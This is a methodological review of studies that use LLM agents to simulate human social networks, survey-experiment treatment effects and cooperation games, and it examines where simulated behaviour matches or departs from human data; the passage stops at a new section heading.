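In online social networks, a few users have a very large number of friends and most have few. The standard explanation is preferential attachment, in which newcomers are more likely to connect to users who are already popular. If the chance of choosing a user with k friends is proportional to k^μ, the exponent μ determines how unevenly friends are distributed. When μ is 0, popularity has no effect on the choice, and no user ends up with far more friends than the rest. When μ is 1, the number of friends follows a power law, so a few users become very popular. When μ is above 1,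 a handful of users receive nearly all the connections.

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 agents would build a scale-free network. They added users one at a time. Each new user saw a shuffled list of existing users, each with a random three-character name and a friend count, and chose whom to connect with. The network became a hub with spokes, with connections spread more unequally than in the networks people form.

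The researchers then hid the friend counts. Without them, newcomers should have formed links at random, but some users still became much more popular than others, and the distribution looked more like a real online network than before. GPT-3.5 chose certain strings of characters more often, so users who happened to have them as names gained more friends.

To remove the bias toward particular names, De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the names at every step while keeping track of who had which friends. The network was now random when friend counts were hidden, but when they were visible it followed a power law with an exponent of 1.93 ± 0.12, close to the value for Twitter. The extreme hubs seen before shuffling had come from attraction to both popular users and particular names.

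In the network with hidden counts, which was built on names, the date users joined made no difference to how many friends they had, and newcomers could become hubs. In the usual form of preferential attachment, early users have an advantage, and the tenth of 1,000 users to join ends up with about ten times as many friends as the last. If the researchers had looked only at how many friends users had, and not at when they joined, the network might have passed for a success.

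GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its preference for certain names may not hold for current models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also object in *The PIMMUR Principles* that these agents never interacted, since a single agent at a time read a list of other users' friend counts. Later work has let agents talk to each other for longer. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) found that LLM agents' social networks show homophily, the tendency of similar users to connect, and social influence, as human networks do. But they found that toxic posting was structured differently among the agents than among people.

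### Heavy tails on Moltbook

The largest population of this kind is on Moltbook, a site like Reddit for AI agents, which opened in January 2026. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 185,000 agents up to early October. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the site cannot verify that an account acts on its own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts.

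Activity on Moltbook has the same general shape as on Reddit, where a few posts attract huge discussions and most get little attention. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. For the large discussions, De Marzo and colleagues fitted a power law in which the share of posts with more than x comments falls as x^−(α−1), and found α = 2.22, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Reddit. Discussions of more than 1,000 comments are therefore about 17 times rarer than those of more than 100 on Moltbook, but only five to eight times rarer on Reddit. Over the whole period, a lognormal curve, which can come from random growth in proportion to size, fitted Moltbook better than a pure power law.

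A heavy tail is poor evidence about causes because many processes produce one, including preferential attachment and a preference for names. One can arise even when nobody pays attention to what others do. Suppose that half of all posts have at least one interesting feature, a quarter have at least two, an eighth have at least three, and so on, and that each feature doubles the number of comments. A post with three features then gets eight times as many comments as a post with none, and one post in eight does at least that well. The share of posts with at least x times the minimum number of comments is 1/x, which is a power law with α = 2, about the value for Moltbook's launch phase.

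Moltbook and Reddit differ more clearly in how upvotes increase with comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it gets about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes, the author's standing and contentious subjects did not account for the difference, and the cause is still unknown.

Discussions can match on one measure even when different processes produce them. On both sites, deeper discussions tend to be narrower, and depth multiplied by width is roughly proportional to the number of comments. A process in which each comment draws one reply on average would produce this relation, with depth and width both growing as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, however, discussions grow almost entirely in width. Most agents reply directly to the post, and their longest chains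 of replies typically stop at three.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped who replied to whom in Moltbook's first week. The network had about as many links as would be expected in a human network of 17,417 members, and the distribution of replies had a heavy tail. But agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them, whereas mutual ties help hold human communities together.

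Researchers may be able to learn about people from the matches that remain. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by score. If users as different as people and AI agents produce the same pattern on the same kind of site, the site itself may produce it, and the users' psychology may matter little. This is the kind of explanation Ross had in mind with minimal models. It seems plausible for the way attention fades, because on both Moltbook and Twitter the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age. The argument would be stronger if researchers changed the ranking and the pattern changed with it. Without such a test, the match could also come from the agents' training on text from sites like Reddit.

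### Requiring several patterns at once

Ecologists who simulate animals and forests met the same difficulty and developed pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. They recommend comparing several candidate models and keeping those that reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as the size of a population and the movements of its members. Each pattern may be weak evidence alone, but few models should reproduce them all. Vu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a study of Scottish farming, in which researchers built and tested a model for each of the 16 combinations of four possible mechanisms.

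De Marzo and colleagues' four networks from 2023 are a small example. Suppose some users in a human network are far more popular than most, no small group has nearly all the links, and early users tend to have more friends.

| What newcomers respond to | Some users far more popular | No group takes nearly all links | Early users have more friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither counts nor names | Fails | | |
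| Friend counts and names | Passes | Fails | |
| Names only | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Friend counts only | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each pattern rules out one candidate, and the last is the most useful because it concerns the history of individual users. Another heavy-tailed quantity, such as the number of comments each user receives, might not have ruled out any, since popular users would probably get more comments under all three remaining candidates.

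The winning model is only the best of the four compared. Newcomers might favour older accounts rather than accounts with many friends, and this would also give early users an advantage. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some randomly chosen accounts extra friends and checking whether newcomers then prefer them.

Pattern-oriented modelling works best when a modeller can remove one mechanism and leave the others alone, as in the 16 farming models. An LLM's tendencies to follow popular users, favour certain names and be polite all come from the same parameters, so nobody can remove just one by deleting a line of code, and changing the prompt may alter several together. De Marzo and colleagues could remove the effect of names because they had guessed the cause and it depended on something in the prompt. When an LLM simulation fails to reproduce a pattern, the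 researcher often can't tell which tendency is responsible.

Taillandier and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want to explain an effect put LLMs inside models whose other parts are explicit, and test individual decisions and interactions as well as the overall outcome. They also ask for evidence that the LLM explains more than a simple rule would in its place. By that standard, an LLM simulation of network growth should explain more than preferential attachment, a rule with one adjustable exponent.

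Unlike with a person, a researcher can put the same LLM agent in the same situation thousands of times, vary one feature, and estimate the rule it follows without looking inside the model. De Marzo and colleagues did something similar with their renamed users, and GPT-3.5's chance of choosing a user appeared to rise in proportion to that user's number of friends. Researchers can check this individual-level pattern against human choices. But the estimate holds only for the situations tested, and even a change as trivial as keeping names fixed produced a different network.

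## Comparisons with human averages and treatment effects

Researchers can also compare agents with people in controlled experiments by checking whether a simulation reproduces two kinds of numerical result. One is the response, which is what people in one condition say or do, such as their average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The other is the treatment effect on that response.

A simulation can be close to the human averages and still miss a treatment effect, or the reverse. Suppose average support for a carbon tax is 60 among people who read nothing and 63 among people who first read a message about it. Simulation A gives 70 and 73, so it overestimates both averages by 10 points but reproduces the message's 3-point effect. Simulation B gives 61 and 61, so it is within 2 points of both averages but shows no effect. B is more useful for estimating how popular the tax is,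 and A for choosing a message.

Treatment effects bear more directly on causes than averages do. If researchers randomly assign people to read a message or not, a 3-point difference between the two groups is due to the message, whatever its readers were like beforehand. That difference still doesn't show how the message worked.

### Forecasting survey experiments

The strongest evidence that LLMs can predict treatment effects comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The original researchers had filed their plans for each experiment before seeing the data. Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to simulate how a representative sample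 would respond to the same materials, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers.

In work published in *Nature* in 2026, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at r = 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Among unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) supports this kind of research but reports that the correlations were low for field experiments, which test interventions in everyday life, and for differences in how demographic groups respond to a treatment.

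A correlation measures how closely the predictions and the real effects follow a straight line, and it isn't lowered when every prediction is too large or too small by the same factor. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 8, then r is exactly 1, although every prediction is double the real effect. Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the *Nature* article that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Halving them would be an easy correction, but researchers need human data to find the right factor, and it may differ for another kind of experiment.

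The result for unpublished studies is evidence that GPT-4 had learned something about how the content of a message changes Americans' answers, and that this knowledge carried over to messages whose results it had never seen. But it need not have learned what goes on in the reader. An experienced campaign manager may know that voters respond better to a message about local jobs than to one about polar bears without being moved by either or being able to say why the first one works.

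According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. This suggests that GPT-4 and the human forecasters made partly different mistakes, and perhaps relied on different clues.

### Simulated participants and exaggerated effects

Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how other people would answer, a job much like the campaign manager's. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) instead told it to imagine that it was a participant in each of 154 experiments, chosen at random from five psychology and management journals. It then read the original scenario and answered the original questions. The researchers repeated this until they had one and a half times as many simulated participants as human ones.

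An effect counted as replicated if it had the same direction as in the original study and was statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance by the usual standard. GPT-4 replicated 76% of the significant main effects but 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. In a later version of the study, with 156 experiments, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 replicated 73 to 81% of main effects and 46 to 63% of interactions.

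The sizes of the effects were much less accurate. The later version found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as human ones. In the first version, only 19% of the original effects fell within the margin of error of the simulated ones. Where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 72% of cases, and the three later models did so in 68 to 83%.

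Some of this exaggeration may come from a lack of variety among the simulated participants. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a message raises support by 3 points among both people and agents, but the standard deviation is 15 for people and only 5 for agents. Then d is 0.2 for people and 0.6 for agents, so the same shift looks three times as large among agents. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable test needs about 16/d² participants per group, which is 400 people but only about 45 agents. An effect too small for a human study to detect can therefore show up clearly among agents.

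Cui and colleagues suggest two explanations for the null results that became significant. GPT-4 may have picked up weak effects that the human studies missed, or it may have produced effects that people don't show. A third possibility, which would also explain the successful replications, is that the agent behaves as people are commonly thought to behave. The researchers who designed these experiments had expectations about how people behave, and an LLM trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same ones. Such an agent would reproduce the results that confirmed the researchers' expectations, and would also show the expected effects where real participants did not.

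Published experiments are also an imperfect measure of how people behave. Cui and colleagues cite one large project in which researchers repeated psychology studies with new human participants and obtained the original result only 36 to 47% of the time, and another in which the rate was 85%. An agent that reproduces a published result may therefore not match how people behave.

Newer models still exaggerate treatment effects. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) applied Cui and colleagues' procedure to 15 studies. The average error in d was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and ranged from 1.25 to 3.90 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 a large effect. In one study, all three of these stronger models gave identical answers throughout a pair of conditions,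 so d had no meaningful value. The paper attributes the exaggeration to the tuning that makes models helpful and agreeable, because it also makes their answers more uniform. If that is right, a more capable model can represent a sample of people less accurately.

### Realistic responses with inaccurate effects

Researchers don't know an experiment's treatment effects before running it, so they usually check a simulation against ordinary survey answers and trust the simulated effects if the answers look human. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether that trust is justified.

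Li and Ji used an existing experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries each received one of 11 climate interventions or none. One intervention told participants that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another asked them to imagine themselves in the future and write a letter to their present selves. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, counted as the number of trees (up to eight) planted in return for participants' work on an online task. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

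They wrote a persona prompt for every participant, with details such as age, country, education, household appliances and politics. If the participant had received an intervention, they added its text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then answered the survey in that person's place.

This let Li and Ji measure two errors. The individual error is the average gap between a person's score and their simulated counterpart's. The effect error is the average gap between the simulated and observed treatment effects, country by country. For comparison, they fitted two regressions, formulas that predict a score from a weighted sum of the same profile details. One, LASSO, shrinks the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero.

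| Error in points | Ordinary regression | LASSO regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Effect error | 4.4 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Effect error, belief | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effect error, policy support | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effect error, action | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

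The LLMs predicted individual answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Checking only the individual answers would not have revealed the larger errors on treatment effects.

The regressions had an advantage, however. Li and Ji fitted a separate formula to the human answers in each condition, so the regressions drew on data about how people responded to each intervention, while the LLMs had only its text. A regression of this kind can't predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried, which is what people want simulations for. The comparison shows that error on individuals is a poor guide to error on treatment effects, but not that a researcher planning a new campaign would do better with a regression. For that purpose, a more useful baseline for the LLMs would be a forecast that the campaign will have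 no effect.

Sampling noise also contributes to the effect errors. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each country had only about 80 people per condition. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, sampling noise alone will make an observed effect differ from the true one by about 2.5 points on average. A good part of the regressions' error may therefore be noise in the human data, and the LLMs' systematic error may be more than twice the regressions'.

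### Choosing prompts by how realistic the answers look

Li and Ji next tried to improve the agents as a researcher would in practice, using only control-group data to choose prompts. They tested five additions to the basic prompt and selected two. The few-shot prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. The reasoning prompt followed a theory of environmentalism in which values shape beliefs, beliefs shape personal norms, and norms shape behaviour. It had the model infer the person's values, beliefs and norms, then answer accordingly.

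The few-shot prompt gave the most realistic individual answers in all three models, so a researcher would have chosen it. But it increased the effect error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. The reasoning prompt reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Its individual answers were sometimes more realistic than before and sometimes less, so a researcher who judged by realism might easily have discarded it.

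Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and one with 14,837 people in 27 countries.

| Experiment | Prompt | Individual error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| 12 countries | Few-shot | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| 12 countries | Reasoning | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| 27 countries | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 27 countries | Few-shot | 10.7 | 3.2 |
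| 27 countries | Reasoning | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects. Realism and effect accuracy sometimes improved together, as they did with the few-shot prompt in the first experiment. But choosing the prompt with the most realistic answers would have given an effect error of 19.3 points, when another prompt had an error of 4.3.

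Accurate individual answers also did little to identify the countries where the simulated effects were accurate. In the 62-country experiment, the correlation between individual error and effect error across countries was only 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's individual answers were most accurate, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten with the most accurate effects. Sampling noise in the human effects would weaken this correlation even if the two errors were closely related, so the evidence from prompts is more convincing.

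### Belief and action

Li and Ji's finding closest to mechanism is that belief and action were more strongly correlated among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini than among people. The correlation among people was 0.11, and those who were surer that climate change is real planted hardly any more trees. Among the simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the few-shot prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. In a straight-line fit, belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in action among people, 15% among agents with the basic prompt and 56% among agents with the reasoning prompt. Li and Ji asked for belief and action in separate requests, so the stronger correlation didn't come from the model keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones.

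The effects of the interventions differed between people and agents in the same way. Across countries, an intervention's effect on people's beliefs was almost uncorrelated with its effect on their actions (−0.03). Among agents given the reasoning prompt, the correlation was 0.82. A campaign planner who relied on those agents would conclude that changing people's beliefs will get them to act, which the human data don't support.

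The reasoning prompt gave the best estimates of treatment effects but the least humanlike relation between belief and action. Both can happen if the other prompts exaggerate effects, because a prompt can then improve the estimates just by making all of them smaller, without making the process that leads from message to behaviour any more human. The high correlation between belief and action is partly due to the prompt, which tells the model to derive behaviour from beliefs and norms. But the basic prompt contained no such instruction, and its correlation was still more than three times the human one.

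Differences between people could explain part of the gap. How many trees someone plants depends on how patient or busy they happen to be, which weakens the human correlation between belief and action even if belief matters a good deal. The agents had almost no such variation because Li and Ji ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Li and Ji also changed the interventions. In one version, the 99% of scientists attributed climate change to natural cycles such as those of the sun. If the agents simply inferred action from belief, reversing the message should have shifted both. The reversal reduced the models' overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points, but the estimates for action moved inconsistently across interventions.

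Telling the model to treat views and everyday behaviour as distinct did not help much either. When Li and Ji told GPT-4o-mini to infer the two separately, the error for action rose by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions they tried. When they told it that behaviour usually changes less than opinions, the error fell by 2.1 points for one intervention, barely changed for another and rose by 8.1 for the third. They conclude that the tight link between belief and action explains only part of the error, and that the models also do not seem to capture how a particular intervention leads to behaviour.

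### Experiments with groups

Almost all of this evidence concerns one person reading a text. Cui and colleagues excluded experiments with group interaction, so their replication rates are not evidence about conformity or polarization. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to social effects. It simulates foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with people. Participants in those experiments decided alone, discussed the problem as equals in a chatroom, or advised a leader who made the final choice.

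GPT-4o agents with personas based on real participants' survey answers matched the human pattern in three experiments when they decided alone. One experiment described the same policy in terms of lives saved or lives lost, another presented a harmful military incident and asked whether the other side had meant it, and the third attributed a peace proposal either to an adversary or to someone else. In groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons.

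Coin tosses would guess the direction at least that well about 11% of the time, so this is modest evidence for prediction and even weaker evidence about interaction. In the human experiments, neither discussion nor consultation with advisers significantly changed the size of the biases, so agents that ignored the others and repeated their individual judgements would also have got the directions right. A better test would use an experiment in which discussion changes what people decide, and check whether it changes the agents' decisions in the same way.

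### Limits of the models and limits of the inference

Most of these figures come from models that are now old. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in 2024. Li and Ji also chose lightweight models, which are cheaper and less capable than the best models of their time, and they list this as a limitation.

Recent models can forecast well, at least when researchers ask them directly for the size of an effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans that economists had filed for their experiments and asked them to predict the results. It used only papers whose results came out after each model's reported training cut-off. For 862 effects from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed by a median of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for a forecast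 of no effect and 0.035 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. GPT-5.1, the oldest model tested, had an average squared error of 0.030 on the same papers.

Vivalt's models read a study's plan and estimated the treatment effect, with a range of likely values, without simulating participants. So predicting treatment effects accurately does not require simulated people. A plan may also reveal what the researchers expect to find, and the models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer.

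Exaggerated effects, uniform answers and an overly tight link between belief and action are faults of particular models and prompts. Better models may not have them, and researchers can already correct for some of them. Zhu and colleagues used a small human sample to measure the error in the simulated answers, then adjusted the estimates from the larger simulated sample. The adjusted estimates were sometimes better than those from the human sample alone.

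Even if a model had none of these faults, the problem of inferring causes would remain. Suppose it predicted exactly how much belief rises when people learn that 99% of climate scientists agree. Those people might treat the figure as evidence, dislike disagreeing with experts, or give the answer they think the researchers want, and the prediction would fit all three explanations.

A model that forecasts well could still help researchers tell competing explanations apart. They could describe dozens of variations on the experiment, such as making the answers anonymous or attributing the same figure to a source that nobody respects, and ask the model which are likely to change the effect most. They would then run the most promising ones with people. If the effect remained when answers were anonymous but disappeared when nobody respected the source, a wish to please the researchers would be an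 unlikely explanation, and the evidence for that would come from the human participants.

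## Comparisons with individual people and their decision rules

Most of the experiments so far recorded one answer per person, which is too little to show how that person decides. In a repeated game, each player makes dozens of choices, so researchers can compare agents with people on the group's average, how much individuals differ, and the decision rule, meaning how a choice depends on what the player and others did before.

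### Cooperation on two networks

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* by replaying a large 2012 Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with LLM agents in place of the human players. In this game, each player can earn more by defecting, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect.

In each round, a player either cooperated with all of their neighbours or defected against all of them. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Neighbours who defected brought the player nothing in either case. With three cooperating neighbours and one defector, a player earned 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting. If everyone cooperated, a player with four neighbours would earn 28 points, and if everyone defected, nobody would earn anything.

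One network was a lattice, a grid in which each of 625 players had four neighbours. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control version of each, the experimenters reshuffled the connections every round without changing anyone's number of neighbours, so players could not build a relationship with the same people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the actions green and brown to make the game harder for a model to recognize, and told the agents that their neighbours were human. After the first round, each prompt gave the last choices and payoffs of the agent and its neighbours. They tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that cooperation levels differed widely. They kept Meta's Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average.

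| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, agents | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, fixed | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agents' cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. Some theories predict more cooperation on uneven networks, but both people and agents cooperated at similar levels on the two fixed networks.

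The agents reproduced the effect of reshuffling less accurately. Reshuffling lowered human cooperation by about 8 percentage points on both networks, but it lowered the agents' cooperation by 5 points on the lattice and raised it by 5 on the uneven network. Of the agents' four averages, the one for the reshuffled uneven network was closest to the human figure, even though the effect of reshuffling on that network had the wrong sign.

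Individual agents' cooperation rates also varied much less than people's did on the lattice, with a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170. Chance could account for most of the agents' spread, since identical players who each cooperated at random 29% of the time would have a standard deviation of about 0.064 over 50 rounds. This is unsurprising, because every agent had the same description (a high-school student) and a prompt that covered only the previous round. The agents therefore had no record from which to develop lasting differences in character, whereas people already differed when they arrived.

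Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found the same narrow spread when they used Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model, and when they varied the randomness of Llama 4's output. The spread was closer to the human one on the fixed uneven network, perhaps because an agent with two neighbours faces a different situation from an agent with 16.

### How agents responded to their neighbours

The stricter test concerned conditional cooperation, the probability that a player cooperates given the player's own last move and the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. In the human data, this probability changes roughly linearly with that share, with separate lines for players who have just cooperated and those who have just defected.

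The agents' curves were often steeper than the human ones and not always straight. On the lattice, after an agent had defected, its curve sloped the opposite way from the human one. The typical gap between the human and simulated probabilities of cooperating was 0.237 after defection and 0.397 after cooperation. For example, if people who had just cooperated did so again half the time, a typical error would put the agents near 10% or 90%.

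Very different decision rules can produce the same average cooperation rate. Players who cooperate with probability 0.6 after cooperating and 0.2 after defecting cooperate in a third of rounds in the long run, usually in streaks. Players who cooperate with probability 0.2 after cooperating and 0.4 after defecting also cooperate in a third of rounds, but they switch more often. On the lattice, people repeated their previous choice 64% of the time. Agents did so 58% of the time, about as often as they would if they chose at random each round, independently of their previous choice, with the same average cooperation rate.

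Even a matching curve would not show that individuals follow the rule it describes, because the curve pools all the players. Suppose half of them cooperate at random 60% of the time, the other half do so 10% of the time, and nobody responds to earlier rounds. Players who have just cooperated will then cooperate again with probability 0.53, while those who have just defected will cooperate with probability 0.25. In the pooled data, people appear to respond to their own last choice, but the difference arises because players who have just cooperated are more likely to be from the 60% group. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to estimate each person's rule individually.

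### Adding players who choose at random

Some of the human participants may have played without any stable strategy. To imitate them, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced some of the agents (20% in their main comparison) with players that chose between the two colours with equal probability.

On the lattice, this made the simulated rises and falls in cooperation follow the human ones more closely, and the correlation between round-to-round changes rose from 0.276 to 0.469. The distribution of individual cooperation rates also moved closer to the human one, but moved slightly further away on the fixed uneven network. The decision rule improved but was still wrong, because the slope after defection was still reversed on the lattice.

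They also tried other shares on the lattice. The distribution gap in the table below is the average difference in cooperation between people and agents of the same rank, with each group ranked from least to most cooperative. The other rows give typical errors, with large misses weighted more heavily.

| Random players | 0% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average cooperation, round by round | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.057 | 0.121 |
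| Distribution gap | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.119 |
| Error in the rule after cooperation | 0.397 | 0.255 | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| Error in the rule after defection | 0.237 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.181 |

The fit was best on all four measures when at least half of the players chose at random. Llama 4 cooperated too little, so adding random players, who cooperate half the time, raised the average towards the human level, and mixing two kinds of player widened the spread. With 90% random players, the pooled rule after cooperation nearly matched the human one, even though the random players ignored their neighbours.

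The LLM agents did contribute to the match with human behavior, since random players cannot produce an early decline in cooperation. The correlation between simulated and human levels of cooperation was highest, at 0.69, with 20 to 30% random players. But a fit that improves as random players replace LLM agents is poor evidence for the LLM agents' decision rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not present adding random players as a fix, and conclude that noise alone does not reproduce how people decide.

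### Choosing the model that fits best

The main experiment used Llama 4 because, of nine models, its average cooperation rate was closest to the human one, so that closeness is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Llama 4 was 7.7 percentage points from the human average on the lattice. If models' averages were scattered evenly between 0 and 1 for reasons that had nothing to do with people, a single model would land within 8 points of the human average 16% of the time, and the closest of nine would do so 79% of the time.

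Results that weren't used to choose a model are better evidence of how well it fits. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model on the lattice, so the uneven network was a partly independent test. The agents reproduced the early decline there but not the effect of reshuffling. The prompt also affects fit, and the researchers report that telling agents their neighbours were human substantially changed the agents' behaviour. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that adjusting prompts and models until simulated people resemble real ones is useful for exploration but lacks the statistical guarantees needed to confirm a hypothesis.

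### Fixed and changing partners in smaller models

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested how changing partners affected five small open models. Each model played 100 rounds with the same partner and 100 in which it was told that its partner kept changing. In a 2022 experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones.

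No model's cooperation fell nearly as much as people's did. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, Falcon stayed above 87%, and Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%, roughly the reverse of the human figures. Averaged over both conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people about 42%, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have picked Phi as a good model of people.

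The study was small, with one run per condition. The agent with changing partners also faced an opponent with no memory, unlike a human participant, so part of the difference may come from the design.

### Five games under small changes

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a larger test that covers more kinds of social behaviour. Bin Tareaf built SILICA, a set of five games with published human results, and ran 12 open models through it 9,115 times. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

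In one of the games, a public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor only 0.4. People typically give about half at first and gradually reduce this to about 15% by the tenth round. In the first round, eight of the 11 models with enough data were within 10 percentage points of the human figure, a margin Bin Tareaf had fixed in advance. In the tenth round, none were. Seven models gave more than in the first round, three gave the same, and the only one that gave less had started at 15%.

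Bin Tareaf also ran players who follow a short rule, giving in proportion to what others gave. Their contributions fell from 48% to 7% of their points, reproducing the human decline. Such a decline can happen without anyone intending to stop giving. If everyone gives 80% of the group's previous average, contributions that start at 48% fall to about 6% by the tenth round.

Human groups usually contribute more when players can pay to punish each other. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option lowered final contributions, by as much as 53 points. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. An agent can therefore use an institution at least as often as people do and still respond to it in the opposite way.

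Bin Tareaf also changed details that carry no information about the game. Most of these changes had little effect (8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant shift), but listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in at most 7%, so even the closest of the twelve fell outside the human range of 20 to 50%.

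SILICA measures the decision rule directly in another game. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, then repeated the series with the model receiving 40 points for rejecting. In the second version, a player who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models, the one trained to reason step by step, set its threshold there. Two raised their thresholds part of the way, and two lowered theirs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

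A model that follows incentives does not necessarily behave like a person. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o cooperated too much in economic games and responded weakly to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its payoff. People do not consistently follow either pattern.

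In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. Several models agreed from the first interaction because every agent saw the names in the same order and picked the one at the top. Bin Tareaf had first thought, wrongly, that they were recalling a known result instead of negotiating. When the list was shuffled separately for each agent, five models that had needed 50 interactions, the fewest the test could detect, needed between 75 and 129. They still settled on a shared favourite name, much as De Marzo and colleagues' agents were drawn to certain user names, but now they had to negotiate to agree on it.

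### How agents change their minds

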